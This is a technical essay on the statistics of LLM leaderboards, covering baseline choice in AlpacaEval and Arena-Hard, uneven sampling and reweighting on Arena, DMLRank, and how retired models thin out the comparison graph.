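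Yamasaki tested the method on football, baseball and tennis results and found that it could improve both predictions and rankings. The repeated steps never make the fit to the data worse, but they aren't guaranteed to reach the best possible fit. The flat stretches can also give two players with different scores a predicted win rate of exactly 50% against each other, so Yamasaki ranks players by average predicted win rate instead of score.

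A learned curve could remove the distortion from random votes by leveling off at 97.5%, but it would still not fit the results of A, B and C in the previous section, because those results violate strong stochastic transitivity.

A better curve would not make weak opponents informative either, because where the curve is nearly flat, a large change in score hardly changes the win rate. If 5% of votes are random, a battle across an 800-point gap has information of about 0.0026 even when the curve is known exactly. This is roughly a quarter of the value in the table.

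### One opponent for every model

Some widely used benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compare every model with the same opponent, called the baseline opponent or anchor. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A candidate model answers a fixed set of prompts, 805 in AlpacaEval and 500 in the first version of Arena-Hard. Another language model, the judge, compares each answer with the baseline's answer to the same prompt. The candidate's win rate determines its place on the leaderboard.

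The comparison graph is a star with the baseline at the centre. Like the five-player chain in the previous section, a star has no loops, so the results can't reveal a failure of additivity. The fitted order is the order of the raw win rates. All models face the same opponent, so none benefits from an easier schedule. But if additivity fails, a different baseline may give a different order. Among A, B and C, B ranks first when C is the baseline, but A ranks first when the baseline is A or B.

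Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much the choice of baseline changes a ranking. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders, because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. They then ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of the positions.

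These figures make the changes look larger than they are, because one model dropping from fifth place to tenth changes six positions even if the other 19 models keep their order. Xu and colleagues also found no cycles in the average win rates, and the departure from additivity that they highlight is modest. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their battles evenly, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under additivity, GPT-4 Turbo should have matched that 68%, but it won 72%. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo would therefore lead GPT-4o by about 33 Elo points, even though they are level in direct comparisons.

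When GPT-4 Turbo judged three models of similar quality, its preferences were intransitive on 8.5% of individual prompts, compared with 4.0% for three models of very different quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was above 20% in both cases. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removed the cycles but left smaller failures of additivity, which mattered most for models close in quality.

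Xu and colleagues then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to a round robin, in which every model meets every other. They used Kendall's correlation to compare the resulting ranking, and AlpacaEval's own, with Arena's human ranking from September 2024. The correlation is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way, and it falls by an equal amount for each pair they order differently. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so each correlation can be converted into the number of pairs in the opposite order from Arena's.

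| Ranking | Without adjustment for answer length | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, single baseline | 35 pairs (correlation 0.632) | 17 pairs (0.821) |
| Round robin | 30 pairs (0.684) | 13 pairs (0.863) |

The round robin agreed with Arena on four or five more pairs than a single baseline did. Adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers made a much larger difference, of 17 or 18 pairs. The round robin also used ten times as many battles as a single baseline, so some of its advantage may come from lower random error. Arena's ranking is an imperfect standard, because it depends on which pairs Arena sampled.

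### Middling models make better baselines

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. They had five judge models compare every pair of 22 models, for 866,250 judgments in total. For each judge, they fitted a ranking to all pairs, then checked how closely it was matched by the ranking from comparisons with a single baseline, using each of the 22 models as the baseline in turn.

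With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. The ranking it produced had a correlation of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking, which means that 5 of the 231 pairs were in a different order. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the pool, with a correlation of 0.818, or 21 pairs in a different order. The average correlation over all 22 baselines was 0.901. It was generally highest for baselines in the middle of the ranking and lower towards both ends.

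o3 was the worst baseline with all five judges. The evidence against weak baselines is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in DeepSeek-V3's ranking, was the second-worst baseline with that judge but better than average with two others. However, when Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the old and weak Falcon 40B was by far the worst, with 11 of 55 pairs in a different order. The two best baselines each had one. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline, had six.

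Extreme baselines do badly because few pairs of models get different results against them. If 10 of the other 21 models beat the baseline on a prompt and 11 lose to it, the prompt separates 10 × 11 = 110 of the 210 pairs among them. If only two models beat the baseline, it separates 2 × 19 = 38 pairs. If p is the share of models that beat the baseline, the share of pairs separated is about 2p(1 − p), twice the formula for the information in a battle. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so wins and losses alone would separate no pairs on those prompts.

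The judges also marked each win as clear or slight, so two models with the same result against the baseline could sometimes still be told apart. With these distinctions included, DeepSeek-V3 gave two models different verdicts on an average of 45.5% of prompts when o3 was the baseline and 61.1% when o3 Mini was, the highest share for any baseline. This share explained about 59% of the variation in how well the baselines reproduced the all-pairs ranking.

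The choice of baseline also determines how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That means about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the baseline and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, but Arena-Hard has only 750. If the better model leads on 60% of the separating prompts instead, the total falls to about 340 with o3 or 250 with o3 Mini.

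With o3 as the baseline, agreement with Arena's human ranking remained well below the average baseline's up to 750 prompts. If the only problem were too few informative prompts, the gap would close as prompts were added, but 750 may still be too few. Alternatively, the models may rank differently against a very strong opponent, for example because some are better at producing an occasional outstanding answer. The experiment does not separate random error from dependence on the baseline.

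Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing a baseline matters about as much as choosing a judge. When every pair of models was compared, the best and worst judges' rankings differed by 0.181 in their correlation with Arena's ranking. The difference between the best and worst baselines was 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the baseline a little, because the researchers tried 22 baselines and only five judges, and the range between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options. o3 was also a much worse baseline than most of the others, so a careless choice would usually lower the correlation by less than these differences.

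A small test can rule out the worst baselines in advance. With just 10 prompts and as few as three models, the researchers could estimate how informative each baseline would be, and these estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results. But whether a baseline is middling depends on the pool of models. A good baseline for 22 models of mixed quality may be too weak for ranking the best five, and any fixed baseline falls towards the bottom of the ranking as new models improve. If it is replaced, new scores can't be compared with older ones.

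### What a baseline saves

The main argument for a single baseline is that it requires fewer judgments. Ranking 22 models on 750 prompts takes about 16,000 judgments with a baseline and 173,250 with all pairs. The number of judgments grows linearly with the number of models when there is a baseline, and quadratically when all pairs are compared. A new model has to be compared only with the baseline, and adding it doesn't change any other model's win rate.

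The scores are also easy to read, because readers can understand a 60% win rate against a named model without knowing how Elo points work. But they can still misread a comparison between two such scores. A model that wins 60% of the time against the baseline does not necessarily beat one that wins 55% of the time.

The saving is smaller when the designs are compared at equal numbers of judgments instead of equal numbers of prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the all-pairs ranking on average agreed with Arena's about as well on 50 prompts as on 750. Single-baseline rankings needed about 600 prompts to come close to that level of agreement. Comparing all 231 pairs on 50 prompts takes 11,550 judgments, and comparing 21 models with a baseline on 600 prompts takes 12,600. The all-pairs design also needs far fewer answers from each model.

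This calculation has limits. Rankings from 50 prompts varied more between samples, and a small set of prompts covers fewer kinds of task. With the smallest judge, Qwen3 8B, single-baseline rankings did better than all-pairs rankings with about 150 or more prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, even the full all-pairs ranking had a correlation of only about 0.5 with Arena's, so disagreements between the judge and human voters could hide a real difference between the designs.

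A baseline is easiest to defend when readers want to compare the other models with it. For example, a team with a new training method may only need to know whether it beats the old one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline in such cases, provided that nobody uses the results to rank the other models against each other. For up to three models, they recommend comparing all pairs, since this takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside baseline.

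A leaderboard can keep the number of judgments per new model low without relying on a single opponent. The 750 judgments that a new model needs against one baseline would also cover 34 prompts against each of 22 models. Xu and colleagues matched the round robin almost exactly with a schedule that picks about five opponents for a new model on a 20-model leaderboard. Lushtaku and colleagues combine a judge's verdicts on a new model with human votes that arenas have already collected, and report that this estimates the model's Arena score with a small error.

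## Uneven sampling of models and the reweighting of votes

Arena draws both models for each battle instead of using a single baseline opponent, and it has drawn some models far more often than others. This uneven sampling makes the scores of rarely shown models less precise. If additivity fails, it can also change the fitted order.

### Random error and schedule error

A model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points after n battles against equally strong opponents whose scores are already well known. That is about 11 points after 1,000 battles and 3.5 after 10,000. The gap between two such models has a standard error of about 16 points after 1,000 battles each and 5 points after 10,000 each.

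The error from the schedule doesn't shrink with more votes. Xing's results imply that a typical pair of models on Arena departs from additivity by about 15 Elo points. Suppose two equally good models each meet 20 opponents and have none in common. If the departures are independent, they average out to about 15/√20 = 3.4 points for each model, so the gap between the two scores is typically off by about 5 points. With 1,000 battles per model, the error from chance is much larger than the error from the schedule. The two are about equal at around 10,000 battles, and the schedule matters more beyond that, as it would for a model with the Arena average of about 43,000 battles across its 427 models.

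This is a rough estimate. Departures would not average out if they went in the same direction, perhaps because one model met mainly weak opponents. The error would be smaller if the two models shared most of their opponents.

*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2025) reports that researchers there found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when all models had a similar number of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results. The researchers warned that a new model could look stronger than it is. Random error alone could cause this, since a model has about a one in six chance of scoring at least 11 points too high after 1,000 battles. A leaderboard with many new models will therefore usually include a few with inflated scores.

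Glicko helps with this problem because it tracks how uncertain each rating is. But it still gives each competitor a single rating, so it can't fit the results of A, B and C any better than a Bradley–Terry model can.

### Who got the battles

Singh and colleagues measured how unevenly Arena had sampled its models up to April 2025. Their audit covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Most of the battles came from Arena's public releases and data it had shared with the AI company Cohere. Snapshots of the leaderboard gave each model's running total of battles.

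Because the battle records were mostly from 2023 and 2024, the researchers collected 5,864 battles of their own between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. They asked the models to identify themselves, which makes Arena discard the vote, so these battles did not affect the scores.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere has models on Arena. The team began the audit after noticing that one of these models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear less often than proprietary models. The paper discloses this.

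For each provider, they report the highest share of a single day's battles that any one of its models took part in.

| Provider | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

By their count, only 38 of the 243 public models still appeared regularly. If Arena had drawn evenly from those 38, each would have taken part in 2/38 of the battles, or about 5%.

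The daily shares come from small samples. With 150 battles a day, 34% is 51 battles and 3.3% is five. Because such small samples are noisy, a model's highest daily share overstates its usual share. Over 39 days, a model with a constant expected share of 26% would probably have a highest daily share of about 34%, and one with an expected share of about 1% would probably reach 3.3%. Noise inflates both figures, but it can't explain the gap between them.

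Even an accurate peak sampling rate is a poor guide to the long run, because a site may show a new model heavily for a few days to score it quickly. Over the whole period, OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's received 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs such as Ai2 and Stanford.

Much of this gap exists because large companies submit more models. Dividing each group's share by its number of models gives a smaller difference:

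| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

On average, a proprietary model received 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and 2.4 times as much as a fully open-source one. This was partly because Arena retired open models more often.

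In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, whoever makes the models, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, saying the correct figure was 40.9%.

The two figures differ mainly because the lower one leaves out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In the table, the two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

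The operators' explanation is also compatible with the measured sampling rates. If Arena favours strong models, and a few companies make most of them, those companies will get most of the battles even if Arena does not favour them by name. By the operators' own account, however, a model's score affects how often visitors see it.

Neither side's figures show that uneven sampling changed the order of any two models. If additivity held, the extra battles given to Google's models would only have narrowed those models' intervals.

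### Battles as training data

Extra battles can also help a provider by supplying prompts from real users. A provider that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to the model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data from its battles.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each copy on Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B as the baseline opponent and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% overall. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with 70%.

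LMArena correctly objected that the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation comes from models that weren't trained for this experiment, and training on Arena data could raise the Arena-Hard score more than the Arena score. The experiment is still good evidence that the data helps on prompts of this kind. If a model rose in rank as a result, that would not be an order reversal, because the training changes the model.

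### Arena's sampling rules

Arena has changed its published sampling rules at least twice since the audit. Under the LMArena (2025) policy dated 8 September, a public model was more likely to appear if its score was higher or more uncertain, as measured by the width of its interval.

By April 2026, Arena described a model's chance of being sampled as "typically uniform", with increases for new or leading models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated later version, still describes sampling as typically uniform, but it allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" and no longer mentions new or leading models. Readers can't work out any pair's sampling probability from these rules.

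In all three versions, Arena says its fit reweights the votes so that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

### How reweighting works

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS set out the method in 2024. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives every vote the same weight. The reweighted fit chooses the scores u that minimise

Σ_t (1/P_t) · (−ln σ(u_winner − u_loser))

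where the sum runs over all votes t, and P_t is the probability with which the site drew the pair in that vote. The term in brackets is the vote's contribution to the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so a minimum here corresponds to a maximum there. A vote on a pair that the site draws 1% of the time counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair that it draws 10% of the time.

On average, a pair's total weight is proportional to how often the site draws it times the weight of each vote, or P × 1/P = 1. Every pair therefore ends up with the same total weight. With very many votes, the balance condition becomes

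Σ_j (p_ij − σ(u_i − u_j)) = 0

which is the condition for equal sampling. The same method works for any other target distribution. If the target share of a pair is r and its actual share is q, each vote on that pair gets a weight of r/q.

Take A, B and C again, with win rates of 55% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 90% for B over C. Suppose a site collects 8,000 votes, 75% of them comparing A with B.

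| Pair | Votes | Share | Weight per vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 6,000 | 75% | 1.33 | 8,000 |
| A–C | 1,000 | 12.5% | 8 | 8,000 |
| B–C | 1,000 | 12.5% | 8 | 8,000 |

Without weights, the fit puts A 16 points ahead of B. Weighting the same votes puts B 51 points ahead of A, as equal sampling did. The standard error of B's lead is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the reversal.

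Reweighting can reduce precision when a pair has few votes. Suppose only 16 of the 8,000 votes were on A and C, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs. The unweighted fit would put A about 34 points ahead of B, with a standard error of about 5 or 6 points. The reweighted fit would still put B 51 points ahead on average, but with a standard error of about 30 points, because a third of the total weight would rest on 16 votes. The unweighted fit is more precise, but it reflects the mix of battles that the site happened to run rather than the intended mix.

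Reweighting also widened the confidence intervals in practice on Arena's leaderboards. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), on 23 July 2025 it introduced an "improved reweighting scheme" that weights battles inversely to how often they appear. The wider intervals produced more ties in the ranking, especially on leaderboards with fewer votes per model.

### When the assurance holds

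Reweighting works only if every pair of models has some chance of meeting, because a pair that never meets has no votes to weight. Chiang and colleagues therefore require each pair's probability to stay above a fixed positive number. On Arena, two models never meet if one leaves before the other arrives. Arena's policy also requires at least one public model in every battle, so two unreleased models can't meet while both are in testing. Reweighting can at most give equal weight to all pairs that met.

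The site also has to account for sampling that depends on earlier results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its opponent, and the site shows the pair a second time only if the new model wins the first battle. Half the time, the new model loses and its recorded win rate stays at 0%. The other half, it wins and gets a second battle, which leaves its win rate at 100% or 50% with equal probability. Its average recorded win rate is 0.5 × 0% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 37.5%, although its true win rate is 50%. The average is too low because the site collects a second result, which could offset the first, only after a win.

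A policy that shows high-scoring models more often causes a milder form of this problem. The bias shrinks as votes accumulate, and Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, so the effect on its scores is probably small. To avoid the bias in win rates, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote using the pair's probability of being drawn at that moment. This works even if that probability depends on earlier votes, as long as it never falls to zero. Weights based on final counts don't have this guarantee, and the changelog's phrase about how often battles appear seems to refer to such counts.

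Whether a vote is included in the fit must also not depend on its result. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. It leaves out battles in which the visitor skips the vote, so all of these votes are wins or losses. Suppose 40% of visitors prefer model i, 30% prefer model j, and 30% see no difference. If everyone votes and a tie counts as half a win, i scores 55%. If those who see no difference skip the vote, i scores 40/70 = 57%. Its measured lead grows from 35 to 50 points, and weighting by pair frequency can't correct this.

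Arena does correct these votes for two other biases. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. For each bias, Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit that estimates the advantage and removes it from the models' scores.

When all these conditions hold, Chiang and colleagues' estimates of pairwise win rates are unbiased for any number of votes, but their Bradley–Terry scores may be biased in small samples and only approach their target as votes accumulate. The target is the set of scores that fits best when all pairs count equally, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Chiang and colleagues compute intervals for these best-fitting scores with a formula that remains valid when the model is wrong.

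### Checking the published code

The September 2025 policy referred anyone who wanted to audit the ranking to FastChat, the software from Arena's early years. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announces a replacement package of the same name. The company says that this package powers the leaderboard and that the company had not maintained FastChat since it became a company.

The package's LMArena listing includes a short example that loads about 140,000 public votes. It reads the two models and the winner of each battle, then fits Bradley–Terry scores without setting any weights. The leaderboard may still be weighted, because the package could calculate weights from the number of votes on each pair, or Arena could supply them when it runs the full fit.

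The 2024 paper's method is not reliable evidence of what the site did either. Chiang and colleagues wrote that they had chosen to deploy formula-based intervals, but according to the changelog, Arena still used resampling until July 2025. The word "improved" in the changelog suggests that Arena already used some kind of reweighting, but doesn't show which kind.

Running any ranking code on the 8,000 votes on A, B and C shows how it weights them. The code weights every vote equally if it puts A 16 points ahead, and every pair equally if it puts B 51 points ahead. The test works only with votes that violate additivity, as these do.

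### Which target to choose

In the example, the unweighted fit is also unbiased if the target is 75% A–B battles and 12.5% each for the other pairs. The two fits differ only in the mix of battles they describe. Reweighting can remove the influence of the actual schedule, but someone still has to choose the target mix.

Equal weight on all pairs is a natural choice for a general leaderboard because it treats all opponents alike and keeps the site's traffic decisions from affecting the target. It suits some readers less well. If each of Arena's 427 models met all the others, the top model would have 426 opponents, only nine of them in the top ten. Equal weighting would put 98% of the weight of its battles on the other 417, many of them old and weak. The order of the best two models would then depend mainly on how often they beat models that few people still use.

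A company choosing between the best two models may prefer a target that covers only strong opponents, or just the direct comparison. Under equal weighting, adding 50 old models to the pool would change the target, even with no new votes on the existing pairs.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, propose DMLRank, a method in which the analyst defines the target before estimating anything, by choosing a formula that turns the full table of win rates into scores. Options include the average win rate and a least-squares version of the Bradley–Terry fit that weights all pairs equally.

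A third option, rank centrality, scores each model by the share of time an imaginary person would spend on it in the long run. The person keeps switching between models and is more likely to switch to one that often beats the current model.

These targets can give different rankings even when every pair counts equally. B ranks above A by average win rate and in the least-squares version. Under Frauen and colleagues' formula for rank centrality, the person spends 40% of the time on A, 36% on B and 24% on C, so A ranks first. B rarely loses to C, so a person who leaves B goes to A 85% of the time.

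DMLRank also accounts for prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding, and A beats C on 80% of coding prompts and 40% of the others, for an overall rate of 60%. If 75% of the votes on A and C come from coding prompts, the recorded rate is 70%. Reweighting by pair leaves it at 70%, because every vote on A and C gets the same weight. DMLRank instead uses the probability that a pair is selected for a given prompt. It would count each coding vote one third as much as each non-coding vote, which brings the rate back to 60%.

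The estimator first uses a machine-learning model to predict the probability of each possible result for every pair on every prompt, including prompts on which nobody compared that pair. It then uses the actual votes to correct these predictions, making larger corrections for pairs that the site rarely selected.

For example, suppose the predictions give i a 50% chance against j on each of 1,000 prompts. The site selects the pair for 10% of prompts, and i wins 60 of the resulting 100 votes. Each win exceeds its prediction by 0.5 and each loss falls short by 0.5, so the total is 10. Because the site selected the pair for one prompt in ten, the method multiplies this total by 10 to get 100, or 0.1 per prompt. The corrected win rate is 50% + 10% = 60%, even though the predictions were poor.

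Frauen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 85% to 97% of runs, depending on the target and the amount of data. Intervals based on the uncorrected predictions did so in 5% to 20%. A version of the method that assumed the Bradley–Terry formula was more accurate than one that did not when the simulated votes followed the formula exactly, but it did worse when they departed from it.

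They then applied the method to 32,980 Arena prompts with votes on 20 models. All three targets gave rankings largely consistent with an earlier published ranking. The Bradley–Terry ranking differed from it the most, but that doesn't show that it is worse, since nobody knows the true order.

The corrections become unstable when some pairs are very unlikely to be selected. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if each prompt produces a vote on only one pair, the average chance of selection is about 0.5% and the multiplier on a typical correction is about 190. With 427 models, the multiplier would be about 91,000. Capping the largest multipliers makes the scores more stable but brings back some of the bias that the multipliers remove.

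DMLRank also assumes that, for a given prompt, neither the site's choice of pair nor the visitor's decision to vote depends on which answer the visitor prefers. If visitors skip the vote more often when the answers are equally good, DMLRank will be biased too.

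## Retired models and thinly connected comparison graphs

Reweighting can't help when two models were never compared because one was removed from the site before the other was added. The fit then has to compare them through chains of battles with other models. Sometimes no such chain exists, and those that do may contain few battles, or only old ones from when visitors asked different questions.

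### When a fit exists

In 1957, the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. proved that maximum likelihood gives a single, finite set of scores exactly when, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. This is the same as being able to get from any model to any other by repeatedly stepping from a winner to a model it beat.

The condition can fail in two ways. If no battle links two groups, adding 100 points to every model in one of them leaves the likelihood unchanged, so infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. If battles do link them but one group won every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the groups grows, so no finite gap is best. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the 2008 NFL season in American football as an example, because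 the Detroit Lions won no games. One group can also win every battle by chance. If the only link between two groups is five battles between equally good models, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one group wins all five.

Software may still print a normal-looking ranking. Many programs start with equal scores and adjust them until the slope of the log-likelihood is close to zero. When one group has won every battle against the other, the slope approaches zero as the gap between them grows, so the program's tolerance determines the gap at which it stops. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 for the slope per linking battle gives a gap of about 1,600 Elo points, and a tolerance of 1 in a million gives about 2,400. When no battles link the groups, common methods leave both with the same average score, however much better one group is.

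### What regularisation adds

Regularisation keeps the scores finite by adding information that did not come from the votes. A simple form gives each model in every pair a small number of imaginary wins, ε, even if the two never met. Yan shows that the order can then depend on ε. In Yan's example, model 1 wins two of its three battles with model 2, model 4 wins two of its three with model 3, and model 1 wins its only battle with model 4. The order is 1, 2, 4, 3 with ε = 0.1, but 1, 4, 2, 3 with ε = 0.5.

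Yan's alternative adds ε only to pairs that have met. This gives finite scores whenever the comparison graph is connected, without linking groups that have no battles between them. In the example, the order is now 1, 2, 4, 3 for every value of ε tested, from 0.001 to 2. But model 1's lead over model 4 falls from 1,200 Elo points at the smallest value to 70 at the largest. The votes contain only one battle between the two models, so the size of the lead comes almost entirely from ε.

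Unless ε is small enough, this method can change the order even when Ford's condition already holds, although Yan states that it never does. Suppose model 1 beats model 2 in 80 of 100 battles and model 3 in 5 of 6. Its odds are 4 to 1 against model 2 and 5 to 1 against model 3, so model 2 ranks above model 3. With ε = 1, the odds become 81 to 21 and 6 to 2, and model 3 ranks above model 2, because the imaginary results have the most influence on pairs with few real ones.

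### Battles as electrical wires

A graph can meet Ford's condition and still link two models too weakly to rank them. Statisticians measure how strongly two models are linked by treating the graph as an electrical circuit, in which each battle is a wire with a resistance of 1. A pair with m battles has m wires side by side, with a combined resistance of 1/m. Resistances add along a chain, and extra routes between two models lower the total. The effective resistance between models i and j, written R_ij, is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole circuit between them.

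The analogy works because random errors combine in the same way. The variance of an estimated lead (the square of its standard error) is inversely proportional to the number of battles. Variances add along a chain, and averaging over several routes reduces them. If the models are nearly equal, the standard error of the lead of i over j is about 347 × √R_ij Elo points. A battle between unequal models provides less information, so it counts as less than a full wire.

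Suppose eight models of nearly equal strength belong to two generations of four, and each pair within a generation has 225 battles. Three of the older models retire before the newer ones arrive. The fourth stays long enough for 100 battles with one newer model, and these are the only battles between the generations.

Two models of the same generation have 225 direct battles. They are also connected through each of the other two models in their generation, and each of these indirect routes counts as half the direct link, or 112.5 battles. The total is 450 battles, so the effective resistance is 1/450. For two models of different generations, neither of which is in the bridging pair, the effective resistance is 1/450 + 1/100 + 1/450 = 0.0144.

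| Models compared | Effective resistance | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Same generation | 0.0022 | 16 points |
| The bridging pair | 0.0100 | 35 points |
| Different generations, one in the bridging pair | 0.0122 | 38 points |
| Different generations, neither in the bridging pair | 0.0144 | 42 points |

This weakness does not show in the number of battles per model, since every model has either 675 or 775. Spreading the same 2,800 battles evenly over all 28 pairs would give each model 700 battles and every lead a standard error of about 17 points.

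Every comparison between the generations depends on the bridging pair. If the older model's lead in that pair comes out 35 points too high by chance, all four older models gain 35 points on all four newer ones. A failure of additivity on this pair would have the same effect, but more votes would not remove the error. A departure from additivity of 15 points, the typical size estimated from Xing's results, would shift all 16 comparisons between the generations by that amount.

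The spectral gap, written λ₂, measures how well the whole graph holds together. To define it, give each model a number z_i so that the numbers add up to zero but are not all zero. The spectral gap is the smallest possible value of

Σ m_ij (z_i − z_j)² / Σ z_i²

where m_ij is the number of battles between i and j, and the upper sum counts each pair once. In the example, giving every older model +1 and every newer model −1 makes all the terms within a generation zero. Only the bridging pair contributes, and the ratio is 100 × 4 / 8 = 50. The best choice of numbers lowers it to 43. With the battles spread evenly, the spectral gap would be 800.

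### An error bound for uneven graphs

The result for uneven schedules that Han and colleagues published in October 2026 rests on an error bound that combines the two measures. Write û for the fitted scores, u* for the true ones and n for the number of models. With probability at least 1 − 1/n², every pair satisfies

|(û_i − û_j) − (u*_i − u*_j)| ≤ C · [√(R_ij · ln n) + (ln n)² / λ₂]

The error in a fitted lead is therefore at most the sum of two terms, one that depends on how weakly the two models are linked and one that depends on the worst bottleneck anywhere in the graph. The constant C depends only on the difference between the highest and lowest true scores. The bound holds for large n if the Bradley–Terry model is true, the battles are independent, this difference stays bounded and the spectral gap grows faster than (ln n)².

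Han and colleagues also show that the first part often depends mainly on the two models' own battle counts. In a well-connected graph where each pair meets at most once, R_ij is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i and d_j are those counts. This approximation would give a standard error of 19 points between the two generations, less than half the true 42.

The second part allows for error caused by the curve that turns scores into win rates. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, two models each have L battles against every other model but never meet each other. The stronger model beats the others two thirds of the time, and the weaker one beats them one third of the time. The stronger model's fitted lead over the weaker one is too large by about 3/(4L) on average, however many opponents they have. With 100 battles against each of 10,000 opponents, their formula gives a bias of 1.3 Elo points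 and a standard error of 0.5. So a connected graph does not guarantee unbiased scores, although this bias is small and shrinks as each pair gets more battles.

The bound doesn't specify the value of C, so a leaderboard can't use it to calculate intervals. It does show which features of a graph to check when models are retired.

### Which models Arena retired

Singh and colleagues counted 205 of Arena's 243 public models as effectively retired because they averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's published code listed only 47 models as retired.

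| Type of model | Models | Retired or inactive | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 80% | about 24 |
| Open-weight | 83 | 87.8% | about 10 |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 89% | about 4 |

Singh and colleagues describe all 205 models as "silently deprecated", but this probably overstates the number. The percentages in the table, which include officially retired models, add up to about 205. If all 47 models listed as retired were among them, 158 were retired without notice.

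Under the policy at the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues object that this wording makes retirement decisions impossible to check, and that prices vary between hosts. Models could also gradually drop out of battles without any decision to retire them, because Arena favored new models, including private test versions, which left fewer battles for the rest.

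By September 2025, LMArena had promised to record every model retired from battle mode in a public list. Under its policy, a model could be retired if it was no longer publicly accessible, if its series had a newer version, or if several providers offered cheaper and strictly better models. The list addresses part of the criticism, but Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to count models as retired once it stopped sampling them regularly, and the policy does not include that commitment.

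They also proposed retiring the bottom 30% of each licence group once the rankings had settled. This would spread removals more evenly, but it would not guarantee strong links between old and new models. Those links depend on which models are on the site at the same time and how often the site pairs them.

### Removing one of four models

Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two types of task to show how retiring models could change a ranking. The table gives their win rates, counting each tie as half a win.

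| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

The first 1,000 battles came mostly from Task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted gradually towards Task 2. One scenario kept all four models throughout, and the other retired D after the first 1,000 battles. Singh and colleagues fitted both sets of results with Arena's older code. Retiring D moved A and D down the ranking and B and C up. They treat the ranking with all four models present as the true one and conclude that retirement makes rankings unreliable when prompts change.

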